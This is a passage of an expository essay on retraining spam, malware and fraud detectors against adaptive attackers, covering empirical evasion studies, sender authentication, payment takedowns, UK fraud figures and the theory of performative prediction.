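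None of this protects a detector from deliberate poisoning. An attacker could submit malware that the detector confidently classifies as legitimate, and the detector would then train on its own wrong label. Alam and colleagues describe defence against such targeted poisoning as an open problem.

### Retraining on unrealistic attacks

Developers can also retrain a detector on attacks they create themselves. The easiest way to create one is to change the numbers that describe a malicious app until the detector passes it. Suppose one feature records whether an app uses the phone's location. A simulated attack can change that feature from 1 to 0 without changing the app's code. A malware author would have to remove or hide the code that uses the location, and the app might then stop working.

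Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, measured how much this matters. They altered real Android malware in ways intended to keep it working, and compared detectors retrained on those apps with detectors retrained on simulated attacks. The procedure was the same in both cases:

1. Train a detector on about 60,000 legitimate and 4,300 malicious apps.
2. Use one kind of attack to alter 40 of the malicious apps.
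3. Add the altered versions to the training data with the label "malware" and retrain.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the attack produces nothing new.

They then altered 100 other malicious apps with a working attack and counted how many each detector caught. One of the two simulated attacks flipped features at random. The other greedily changed features one at a time to lower the detector's score while keeping the total change small.

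Drebin uses yes-or-no features, and the attacks that worked against it did so by hiding suspicious function calls, encrypting pieces of text or disguising permission requests. MaMaDroid uses information about how functions call one another, and the attacks on it moved code to different places in the app.

| Detector and working attack | Not retrained | Retrained on greedy changes | Retrained on random changes | Retrained on the working attack |
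|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, hidden function calls | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| Drebin, encrypted text | 80% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Drebin, disguised permissions | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Drebin as a neural network, disguised permissions | 61% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid, code moved at random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid, code moved using statistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Each percentage point is one app, and a few of the paper's figures differ by several points between its text and its tables, so small differences mean little. The larger differences are much too big to be explained by either problem. Retraining on simulated attacks gave Drebin some protection against disguised permissions but gave MaMaDroid none against moved code. Moving code changes many of MaMaDroid's features at once, which neither simulation imitated. In one case, retraining on greedy changes made the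 neural network catch 11 fewer apps.

Retraining on working attacks didn't always help much. It raised the neural network's detection rate from 77% to 80% for apps with hidden function calls, and left it at 84% for apps with encrypted text.

The retrained detectors separated ordinary malware from legitimate apps about as well as before, with an AUC above 99% for Drebin and above 90% for MaMaDroid. But AUC doesn't measure how many legitimate apps a detector blocks at the threshold in use, so some of the extra detections could have come with extra false positives.

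The test also favoured the detectors retrained on working attacks, because the attacker then used the same method on new apps. Berger and colleagues therefore tried each retrained detector against other working attacks. Drebin usually improved. For example, retraining it on hidden function calls raised its detection of disguised permissions by 33 percentage points. But retraining on one working attack can also make a detector worse at catching another. When they retrained the neural network on either hidden function calls or encrypted text, it caught 7 percentage points fewer apps with disguised permissions.

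The same problem could affect the card-fraud detector that Zeager and colleagues retrained on predicted tactics, because a real fraudster can use only the cards he has stolen, at shops that will accept them. Developers can check for this before deployment by keeping some kinds of realistic attack out of the training data and comparing how many of those attacks the old and new detectors catch at the same false positive rate.

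## What helped where retraining was not enough?

Retraining changes how much weight a detector gives to each piece of evidence. This helps little if attackers can easily change that evidence, as spammers can with the wording of a message. Some defences instead relied on evidence that is harder to change, and others made attacks less profitable even when the detector missed them.

### Checking the sender

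Spammers can write anything in a message, but they can't hide the IP address of the computer that delivers it, so mail providers share blocklists of addresses that have sent spam. In 2007 most blocklists changed once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then switched addresses.

Other spammers rented home computers that specialists had infected with malware. One supplier charged $3 per computer per month. If a blocklist made each computer useless after 100,000 messages, the rent would add only 0.003 cents to the cost of a message, so a blocklist can force spammers to keep switching computers without costing them much. It also blocks legitimate mail if an honest sender inherits an IP address with a bad record or shares one with a spammer.

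Email senders can put any address in the "from" line, so a spammer can impersonate someone the recipient trusts. Domain authentication makes this harder. Under SPF, one of the main schemes, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks each message against the list.

Sender authentication proves which domain sent a message, but not that the sender is honest. When a related scheme called SenderID appeared in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains, published the right records and passed the check.

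Authentication is more useful when the filter also keeps a reputation for each domain. The filter can then accept mail from a bank that has sent legitimate mail for years and be stricter with a domain it has never seen. But spammers could buy domains in bulk for under $1 each, so they could cheaply replace any that got a bad reputation. Authentication was better at protecting good senders from false positives and impersonation than at identifying spammers.

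Adoption was also slow. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites earlier surveys that found SPF records for only 45% to 54% of the million most popular domains. A provider couldn't reject all unauthenticated mail while so many legitimate senders lacked SPF records.

Large providers eventually used their size to change this. In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication, and its users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In 2024 Gmail and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, which for Gmail are those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Gmail temporarily limits the mail it accepts from bulk senders that fail the SPF check (Google, *Email sender guidelines FAQ*).

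By October 2024, Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion for the year, according to figures from a Google manager reported by tech360.tv. The number of bulk senders following good security practices had risen by 50%. Valimail, an email authentication company, called the impact enormous in its blog post *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

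However, these figures count unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so a spammer who authenticates his own domain disappears from the count just as an honest newsletter does. The 265 billion messages also equal only about 18 days of the unwanted mail that Gmail was already blocking, at nearly 15 billion messages a day. The rules clearly changed how senders behave and probably made impersonation harder, but the figures don't show whether less spam reached inboxes or whether spammers' costs rose.

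### Matching copies as well as scoring them

A spammer can easily beat either similarity matching or a trained filter alone, but has to do much more work when a provider uses both.

Suppose a spammer wants to reach 10 million people, one in 20 of his random variants gets past the filter, and matching blocks any message after 10,000 copies.

| Defence | What the spammer needs | Variants he has to try |
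|---|---|---|
| Trained filter only | One variant that passes | About 20 |
| Matching only | 1,000 different variants | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 different variants that all pass | About 20,000 |

The attacker's work multiplies because every variant has to beat both defences, and changes that beat one can make the other harder to beat. For instance, the random dictionary words that Lowd and Meek tested would confuse matching, but they made messages look more like spam.

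A spammer with a long list of innocuous words could reduce the extra work by using a different mix of them in each copy. Researchers at AOL and IBM tried to make matching more reliable against such changes by taking several fingerprints of each message or looking for characteristic sequences of words.

The combination is probably weaker now that language models make new variants easy to produce. It also offers little protection against small, targeted attacks, which may involve too few copies for matching to work.

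### Features that malware can't do without

For malware, defenders looked for features that an attacker can't remove without breaking the malware. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on PDF files, which can carry malicious scripts. A PDF is a tree of objects, such as pages and scripts. One of their detectors, SL2013, checks which of 6,087 common paths through this tree a file contains, and a newer version, Hidost, uses 961 paths.

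Their main attack was a program called EvadeML, which works as follows:

1. It makes many variants of a malicious PDF by deleting, inserting and swapping objects.
2. It opens each variant in an isolated test system to check that it still does harm, and gets the detector's score for it.
3. It keeps the most promising variants and alters them again, for up to 20 rounds.

EvadeML got 84 of 100 malicious files past SL2013 and 98 past Hidost.

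Tong and colleagues then looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without disabling the malware. One example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. They found only eight among SL2013's 6,087 features. When they instead selected the eight features that best separated malicious from harmless files, only three were conserved. Some of the most telling signs of malware, such as a missing author name, were there only because attackers hadn't bothered to hide them.

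A detector that used only the eight conserved features blocked all 100 files, whatever EvadeML did to them. But it missed 11% of ordinary malware while blocking 4% of legitimate PDFs, which makes it impractical. Harmless files can contain scripts too, and the detector did not use the other features that would separate them from malicious ones.

A compromise was to keep all the features but make simulated attacks more realistic by letting the attacker change any feature except the conserved ones. The table shows how many of the 100 files each detector still blocked when EvadeML attacked it.

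| Version of the detector | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 |
| Retrained on simulated attacks | 62 | 70 |
| Retrained on simulated attacks that left conserved features unchanged | 87 | 100 |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own attacks | 96 | 98 |

Detectors retrained on EvadeML and detectors retrained with conserved features did about equally well on Hidost. Neither had trained on MalGAN, an attack that only adds features to a malicious file. MalGAN evaded the detectors retrained on EvadeML almost every time, but never evaded those retrained with conserved features.

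This is better evidence that the detectors can keep pace with attackers than a high score against a familiar attack. The detectors also separated ordinary malicious and harmless files almost as well as before, though they did slightly worse at very low false positive rates. But the test used only 100 malicious files of one type, and it didn't measure how much work an attacker would need to find another way past them.

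Relying on conserved features also has a weakness, because the detector may fail to notice a feature that the malware needs. In one attack, Tong and colleagues wrote the names of script commands in numeric codes, which PDF readers understand but the detector's software did not. A detector that relied only on conserved features then missed every file, while one retrained with them blocked 98%. In another attack, they put malicious scripts on unusual paths that SL2013 and Hidost didn't record, which got some PDFs past both kinds of detector. Developers can fix such gaps only by improving how the software reads files, since retraining can't use information that the software doesn't record.

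### Detectors that can't be talked down

Attackers can also leave the malicious content in place and add innocent content around it. This works because most detectors accept evidence of innocence. A monotonic classifier doesn't. If x′ contains everything in x and perhaps more, its score f must satisfy

f(x′) ≥ f(x)

If a sample is over the threshold, it must stay over it however much innocent material the attacker adds. For a filter that adds up word weights, this means no weight can be negative.

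In the earlier example, retraining stopped "agenda" and "minutes" from counting in a message's favour, but the spammer could then look for other words with negative weights. A monotonic filter has no negative weights, so he has no such words to find. He has to remove or disguise the suspicious words instead, which may lose him customers.

The drawback is that innocent words no longer help genuine messages either, as happened with the colleague's message about the agenda after retraining. The accuracy a real detector loses therefore depends on how much it relied on signs of innocence.

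The guarantee also depends on which features the detector uses. Adding innocent words can't reduce the number of suspicious words in a message, but it does reduce their share of the total. Padding can therefore still fool a detector that uses the share, even one whose score never falls when the share rises.

A monotonic detector using the same features as SL2013 would be immune to MalGAN, which only adds features. It could still be evaded by EvadeML, which can also delete them, and by the Android attacks that hid function calls and encrypted text. Conserved features and monotonic scoring therefore complement each other. If a detector gave weight only to features malware can't do without, and never lowered its score for innocent content, neither adding nor deleting features would help an attacker. But it would also have the least evidence for telling malware from an unusual legitimate file.

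### Closing the spammers' bank accounts

Filters reduce the share of spam that gets delivered, but sending email is so cheap that spammers can make up for this by sending more. Some researchers therefore proposed requiring the sender of an email to make a small payment or have their computer solve a time-consuming puzzle. Both ideas were hard to introduce because they would work only if most people used them, and few people had a reason to go first.

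Others looked at how spammers earned money. Many spammers advertised medicines, imitation watches or pirated software for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops and took card payments. A pharmaceutical programme typically paid the spammer 40% of each sale.

In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from these shops and traced the payments. They got transaction details for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three of these banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam the team studied.

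A bank account was also much harder to replace than anything else the shops needed. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, noted that a shop could replace a blocked domain within minutes for a few dollars, while a new banking relationship could take weeks. Banks also commonly held back 10% of a high-risk shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputed payments. A programme with sales of $1 million a month could have about $600,000 held back, and could lose it all if the bank closed its account.

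Attackers can replace cheaper resources more easily. Researchers helped Twitter suspend millions of fake accounts that merchants had created for sale. At first, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended on delivery, but two weeks later only 50% were, and the merchants hadn't raised their prices.

From about 2010, brand owners and card networks began acting against the shops' accounts. A brand owner made a test purchase and sent the evidence to Visa or MasterCard, which identified the shop's bank. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the bank faced increasing fines if it neither contested the complaint nor acted on it. The shop usually lost its account within a month, according to Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*, a summary of Krebs's reporting.

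McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years. A focused campaign of complaints by software companies severely reduced card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful action against online pharmacies had a smaller effect, but some programmes closed, some turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer visitors completed their orders. Visa tightened its rules during the same period, so the effects of the rules are hard to separate from those of the complaints.

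The shops responded by trying to recognise the test purchases. McCoy (2016) reported in a conference talk that the shops' payment processors used ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists to reject suspected investigators. The defenders now had to evade a detector themselves. Each refused test purchase slowed the complaints, but screening too strictly risked losing genuine sales.

Closing accounts raises attackers' costs but doesn't improve a filter's detection rate. The evidence that it raises costs is stronger than for any of the spam defences above. Its effect on harm is less certain, because *Priceless* measured what happened to the shops, not how much spam people received. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Closing accounts would also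 do little against phishing and malware, because the people behind them don't need to take card payments from their victims.

### Chips, passcodes and remote payments

Card companies also changed what criminals need to commit fraud by adding chips to cards. Fraudsters used to make counterfeit cards by copying the data on the magnetic stripe, but a chip is much harder to copy. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which compiles figures from British banks and card companies, says counterfeit fraud has declined since 2008 because of chips in the UK and later abroad. Criminals can still copy the stripe, but they mostly have to use the fake card in countries without chip technology.

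The table shows losses and prevented fraud in millions of pounds.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 96.3 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 104.0 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 432.3 | 506.4 | 452.6 | 360.5 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | 618.1 | 671.4 | 574.2 | 551.3 | 594.9 |
| Card fraud prevented | 986.0 | 1,126.4 | 983.4 | 1,021.6 | 1,333.3 |
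| Payments that victims authorised | Not comparable | Not comparable | 420.7 | 459.7 | 576.4 |

Chips can't protect remote purchases, where the buyer only types in the card's details. Fraud on these purchases made up 70% of card fraud losses in 2016 and 71% in 2025, so any large shift from counterfeit cards to remote purchases must have happened before 2016. Some of that shift would have happened without chips, because the growth of online shopping gave fraudsters more opportunities.

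Strong customer authentication was meant to protect remote purchases by requiring further proof of identity, often a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone, so that stolen card details alone would not be enough. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank reported that the requirement, introduced in 2020, had helped to reduce fraud. Card fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require this check.

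That comparison probably exaggerates how much fraud authentication prevents. Payments to distant shops may be riskier anyway, and fraudsters can choose shops that don't ask for a passcode. If they do, some of the fraud moves to those shops instead of being prevented.

The British figures also suggest that fraudsters now have to work harder. In 2016 they stole £432 million through remote purchases, using about 1.4 million cards. In 2025 they stole slightly less but needed 3.2 million cards, so the average loss per card fell from £301 to £132. UK Finance credits passcodes for this fall, though it warns that criminals trick customers into revealing them. But the average had already fallen to £218 by 2019, before the European requirement took effect. About half of the fall must therefore have another cause, such as better fraud detection, smaller purchases or banks that introduced passcodes early.

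Detection also improved, with banks stopping 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. Attempted fraud grew by about a fifth over the same period, so losses fell by only 4%, though they fell by about a third relative to total card spending. The prevention rate doesn't count genuine payments that banks refused by mistake, so banks could have raised it by refusing more payments.

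### When victims make the payment themselves

A passcode can show that a customer approved a payment, but not that the customer understood what the payment was for. In authorised payment fraud, the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. British losses from these scams rose by £156 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses from payments that customers hadn't authorised fell by £80 million, so total losses rose from £1.20 billion to £1.28 billion.

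One would expect this if criminals had switched methods, but the totals can't prove that they did. Online advertising and social media also made it easier to find victims, and the criminals behind investment scams may not be the ones who used to steal card details. The timing is also uncertain, because UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the first payment. New rules in October 2024 required banks to reimburse many victims, which may have encouraged more people to report scams.

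In some authorised fraud, the criminal poses as a bank, a solicitor or another party that the victim means to pay. Banks now check whether the account holder's name matches the intended recipient and show warnings before the payment goes through. The share of authorised fraud losses from these scams fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

Name checks can't stop someone from paying a fraudster they believe is an honest seller or investment adviser. Losses from such scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. These scams are difficult for a detector to recognise because customers use their own accounts and often start with small payments. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case.

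Bank transfers in the EEA show a similar pattern. According to the joint European report cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), more than half of transfer fraud by value involved manipulating the payer. The EBA put total losses on transfers at €2.2 billion in 2024, 16% more than the year before. Card fraud rose faster, by 29% to €1.3 billion, so criminals had not simply moved from cards to transfers. Total fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments.

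The kind of fraud also affects who bears the loss. British banks refund nearly all victims of unauthorised card fraud, but victims of authorised fraud got back only 61% of their money in 2025. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. A defence that pushes criminals from card fraud towards scams can therefore leave customers worse off even if total losses stay the same.

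## Under what conditions does repeated retraining settle down?

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, the spammer and the retrained filter kept cycling for as long as the game lasted. In other models the contest settles down, but only under assumptions that real attackers may not meet. Depending on the model, settling down can mean that the attacker runs out of new moves, that his average gain levels off, or that retraining starts to return the same detector every time.

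### Training on simulated attacks until none is new

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, studied a defender who plays out the contest on a computer before deploying anything. Their procedure, RAD (short for retraining with adversarial examples), needs a model of the attacker. This is a program that takes a detector and a malicious item, and returns the altered version that the attacker would send. RAD then runs in a loop:

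1. Train a detector on the original data and all the altered items collected so far.
2. For each malicious item in the original data, work out how the attacker would alter it to get past this detector.
3. Add any altered version that isn't yet in the training data, with the label "malicious".
4. Go back to step 1, unless step 3 found nothing to add.

If the number of possible items is finite, the loop must end, because every round adds at least one new item. But the limit this puts on the number of rounds can be too large to be useful. With 2,000 yes-or-no features, as in one of the spam tests, the number of possible emails has more than 600 digits. In practice, the runs that ended took only 5 to 20 rounds.

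The defender wants a low adversarial risk, which is the detector's total loss after every attacker has responded to it:

adversarial risk = loss on legitimate items + loss on malicious items altered to evade this detector

(Li and colleagues add a penalty for complicated detectors, which doesn't affect the argument.) Minimising this directly is hard because every change to the detector also changes the attacks. An earlier general method could handle only 10 to 30 features.

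RAD avoids the difficulty because of what must be true in its last round. The loop stops only when the training data already contains every attack that the model predicts against the final detector. The final training loss therefore includes the loss on all those attacks. It also includes the loss on the original malicious items and on older attacks, which can't be negative. So

lowest achievable adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk of the final detector ≤ final training loss

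Suppose the loss counts mistakes, and the final detector makes 12 on its training data. If attackers behave as the model predicts, the detector will make at most 12 mistakes on the original items after attackers have altered the malicious ones. But retraining can also end with a poor detector. If it makes 500 mistakes on its training data, the guarantee still holds but is of little use. The guarantee also doesn't cover items outside the training data.

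Li and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes old attacks or changes their weight, for instance to restore the original ratio of malicious to legitimate items. Suppose a spammer can pad his messages with innocuous words from list A or list B. The filter learns to ignore list A, so he switches to list B. If the defender then replaces the old padded messages with the new ones, the retrained filter again treats words from list A as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer can go back to using them. The cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' game had the same form. If the defender keeps both kinds of padded message in the training data, neither list will work against a filter that is able to learn to ignore both.

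In tests on emails from the energy company Enron with 30 features, RAD did nearly as well as the exact method and ran much faster. With 2,000 features, the retrained filters stayed accurate however easily the simulated spammer could alter messages. In a separate test on handwritten digits, retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They retrained a filter against a model of how these people behaved, and the retrained filter recognised more of the people's attempts than an ordinary filter did. The test favoured the retrained filter because the model came from the same experiment. The people's attempts were also much weaker than the computer-optimised attacks.

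The guarantee fails if real attackers find better evasions than the simulated ones. RAD still worked when the defender used the wrong formula for the attacker's costs. Being wrong about what attackers can change matters more. For example, retraining the malware detector MaMaDroid on simulated attacks gave it no protection against attackers who moved code.

### Learning from attacks as they happen

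A defender who can't predict attacks has to learn from real ones. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares such a defender with one who plans everything in advance. It describes a company's systems as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and from there into a database.

In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps. The attacker sees the division and chooses a route. The defender then learns which steps the attacker used. Money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker but never blocks it completely. At the start the defender knows none of the steps and discovers each one only when an attacker uses it.

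The defender sets the budget by a rule called the multiplicative update:

budget share of a step ∝ g^(N / w)

N is the number of attacks so far that used the step, w measures how hard the step is to defend, and g is a number greater than 1. Each attack multiplies the weight of the steps it used, by a larger factor for steps that are easier to defend. The defender then rescales all the shares to fit the budget.

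How strongly the defender reacts depends on the size of g. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are two equally rewarding routes, each a single step with w = 1. The defender knows about both, and the attacker always takes the less defended one.

| Defender's rule | Attacker's average cost per attack |
|---|---|
| Always split the budget evenly | 5 |
| Move the whole budget to the route attacked last | 0, after the first attack |
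| Multiplicative update with g = 1.2 | 4.8 |

Overreacting fails because it leaves the other route undefended, and the attacker can see this. The gradual rule always stays close to an even split, so the attacker gains little by switching between routes.

If only one route is worth attacking, the gradual rule also shifts the budget toward it, reaching 86% after ten attacks on that route and 97% after twenty. The attacker's cost approaches 10, the most any division of the budget could impose, compared with 5 under an even split.

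Barth and colleagues measured the attacker's return as his total reward divided by his total cost. They proved that for any margin δ above zero, after enough rounds,

return against the reactive defender ≤ (1 + δ) × return against the best fixed defence

Someone who knew every step and every reward could choose the best defence in advance, but could never change it. The result holds for any sequence of attacks, including irrational ones. It requires g to shrink towards 1 as attacks accumulate. In the two-route example, g is about 1.8 after the first attack and 1.1 after the hundredth.

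The number of rounds needed can be large. For the same two routes, the formula from Barth and colleagues guarantees a return within 10% of the benchmark only after about 28,000 attacks, and within a factor of two after about 940. These are worst-case figures, and the defender in the example got close much sooner. Barth and colleagues also proved that no reactive strategy can improve on their rule in the worst case.

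A reactive defender can do better than one who plans in advance with poor information. If ten targets look alike and only one is valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one it is has to defend all ten equally. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the planner knew the valuable one. The reactive defender learns which target is valuable by seeing where the attacks go.

The theorem depends on two conditions about the defender:

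- No single attack is catastrophic. A defender who learns only from past attacks has to survive them.
- The defender can move spending freely, for example by reassigning staff from firewalls to databases at little cost.

Barth and colleagues advise security managers to consider all past attacks but to discount older ones exponentially. Their formula counts old and new attacks equally, so this advice doesn't follow directly from the theorem. The advice is compatible with the warning about RAD because the two concern different resources. Money spent defending an old route can't be spent on a new one, but an old attack takes up almost no room in a training set. A defender can therefore move staff to new problems and still keep the old examples.

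### When the data respond to the detector

The theory of performative prediction covers the ordinary routine of deploying a detector, collecting the data that results, and retraining on it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

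- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how much the data react. If the model's parameters change by a distance r, the data change by at most εr. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises for each unit of distance from the best model. If γ is large, the data point clearly to one model.
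- **Smoothness, β**, is the most by which the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give a short version of the proof:

1. If two deployed models are a distance r apart, the data they produce differ by at most εr.
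2. At the model that is best for one set of data, the slope of the loss on that data is zero. On the other set, the slope at the same point is at most βεr.
3. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the best model for the other set is at most (εβ/γ) × r away.

Each retraining therefore moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the one before. If this ratio is below 1, the moves shrink towards zero.

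For a simple example, let θ be the weight that a filter gives to one suspicious word. If the filter ignores the word, spammers use it freely and the data justify a weight of 1. The more the filter penalises it, the less spammers use it and the lower the justified weight. Suppose the data have a mean of 1 − εθ, and the filter minimises the squared loss (y − θ)², where y is a data point. For this loss, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. The best new weight is the mean of the data, which gives the rule

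new weight = 1 − ε × old weight

| Sensitivity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 |

At a sensitivity of 0.5, each retraining halves the distance between the filter's weight and the stable weight of about 0.67. At 1.2, a stable weight of about 0.45 exists, but each retraining moves the filter's weight 20% further from it. Real filters have limited weights. If this filter's weight must stay between 0 and 1, it ends up alternating between 0 and 1 forever, much like the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

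Perdomo and colleagues simulated repeated retraining using data about 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of the ten features used to score them. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the borrowers could alter those features only a little, but diverged when they could alter them a lot.

A sudden reaction to the model can also prevent retraining from settling. In another of the paper's examples, all the data equal 1 if θ is below a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining moves θ back and forth between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Spammers could cause such a jump if they all dropped a trick at once when it stopped being profitable. If their costs differ, they will drop it at different times and the change will be smoother.

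### A stable detector can be a bad one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from deploying it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that results from its own deployment. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that in general neither property implies the other.

Consider a large mail provider that can use a word filter or a filter that blocks unauthenticated mail. At first few honest senders authenticate their messages, so the authentication filter would block many of them. If the provider adopted it anyway, honest senders would start to authenticate, as bulk senders did when Gmail tightened its rules. These error rates are invented:

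| Filter in use | Word filter's errors on the resulting mail | Authentication filter's errors on the resulting mail |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 10% | 15% |
| Authentication filter | 8% | 5% |

Both filters are stable, because each makes fewer errors than the other on the mail that arrives while it is in use. A provider that starts with the word filter will keep it at every retraining. Switching to the authentication filter would halve its errors, but the provider can't learn this from the mail it collects while using the word filter.

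Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They distinguish learning (fitting the current data better) from steering (changing the data to make prediction easier). The authentication filter's advantage comes from steering, but ordinary retraining optimizes only for learning.

A company can easily check whether its detector is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it improves. Checking whether the detector is optimal would require knowing how attackers and customers would respond to every alternative.

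Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the sensitivity is low and the loss curves sharply:

distance between them ≤ 2Lε / γ

L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data. The result is most reassuring when attackers hardly react to the detector, which is also when they pose the least problem.

Retraining would also stop changing a filter if spammers had disguised their mail so well that no filter could recognise it. Stability also doesn't measure how much spam arrives, so harm can rise while the filter stays the same.

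### What can still work when attackers react strongly

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model can be PPAD-hard when the sensitivity is too high for the original theorem. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. This difficulty can begin when εβ/γ is only just above 1. This is a worst-case result, and some problems beyond the limit are easy. In the example with a sensitivity of 1.2, the stable weight can be calculated directly as 1/2.2.

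*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the difficulty by changing retraining in two ways. The company trains each new model on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest data. It then uses a random mixture of all the models it has trained. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

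They proved that the mixture comes close to stability however the data react, even if they jump. After T rounds with a strongly convex loss, its expected loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most

G² × (log T + 1) / (2γT)

where G is the steepest slope the loss can have. Between 100 and 1,000 rounds, this limit falls by a factor of about seven. Farina and Perdomo also covered logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, to which the original theorem doesn't apply.

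In the word-weight example with a sensitivity of 1.2, the filter's weight swung more widely with each retraining when it trained only on the latest data. If it trains on all the data so far, its weights are 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44, 0.448 and 0.451, approaching the stable value of about 0.45. The individual models also settle down here, although the theorem guarantees this only for the mixture.

Using a mixture is awkward in security because the basic theorem assumes that the data depend on whichever model the company draws at random. A spammer may instead study the whole collection and write messages that get past most of it, or keep resending a message until it reaches a weak old version. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of models, but a stable mixture could still let a lot of spam through.

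Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a penalty on large predictions to control the reaction. He assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In the word-weight example, the stable signal is the 1 in 1 − εθ. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the rule becomes

new weight = (1 − ε × old weight) / (1 + λ)

In this example, retraining converges whenever the sensitivity ε is less than 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty. With ε = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the weight starts at 0, moves to 0.67, 0.13, 0.56 and 0.22 in successive rounds, and eventually settles at 0.37. The penalty makes retraining converge here and also changes the weight at which it settles.

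If the reaction is exactly linear and constant, the company doesn't have to wait for retraining to settle. Hardt shows that it can calculate how strongly the data react from just three consecutive models, and then work out which model would be stable without the penalty. In the example, the first move is 0.67 and the second is −0.53, which is −0.8 times the first. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.5 gives the sensitivity of 1.2. The calculation would be less reliable with noisy data or a changing reaction.

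Such a penalty might suit a spam filter. Lowd and Meek found that logistic regression was easy to beat by probing because it gave some words very large weights, and a penalty on weights would shrink them. But Hardt also assumes that changing the detector never causes a completely new kind of item to appear or an old kind to vanish. When the environment keeps changing, he proves only that the influence of the starting model fades. The retrained model may keep changing with the environment and never settle.

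### Which assumptions fit spam, fraud and malware

The conditions on the defender fit spam best. One delivered spam does little harm, and a large mail provider sees enough attacks for guarantees that need tens of thousands of rounds. Worldline's customers suffered about 400 card frauds a day, so 28,000 frauds would take 70 days, and a real payment system has far more than two routes to defend. Most single frauds are also survivable, but one malware infection can shut down a company.

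Defenders can reassign analysts and retrain filters fairly easily, so the condition about moving spending is plausible for that kind of work. It is much less plausible for chips in payment cards or sender authentication, which take years to introduce.

Defenders often haven't learned about one attack when the next one starts, although Barth and colleagues assume they have. Mail users can report spam the same day, while a chargeback may take 45 days and some malware never gets a correct label. The delay also slows convergence in performative prediction. If each retraining halves the distance to the stable model, seven rounds bring it within 1% of the original distance. With a 45-day wait for labels in every round, those seven rounds would take 315 days. If each round removed only a tenth of the remaining distance, it would take 44 rounds, or more than five years.

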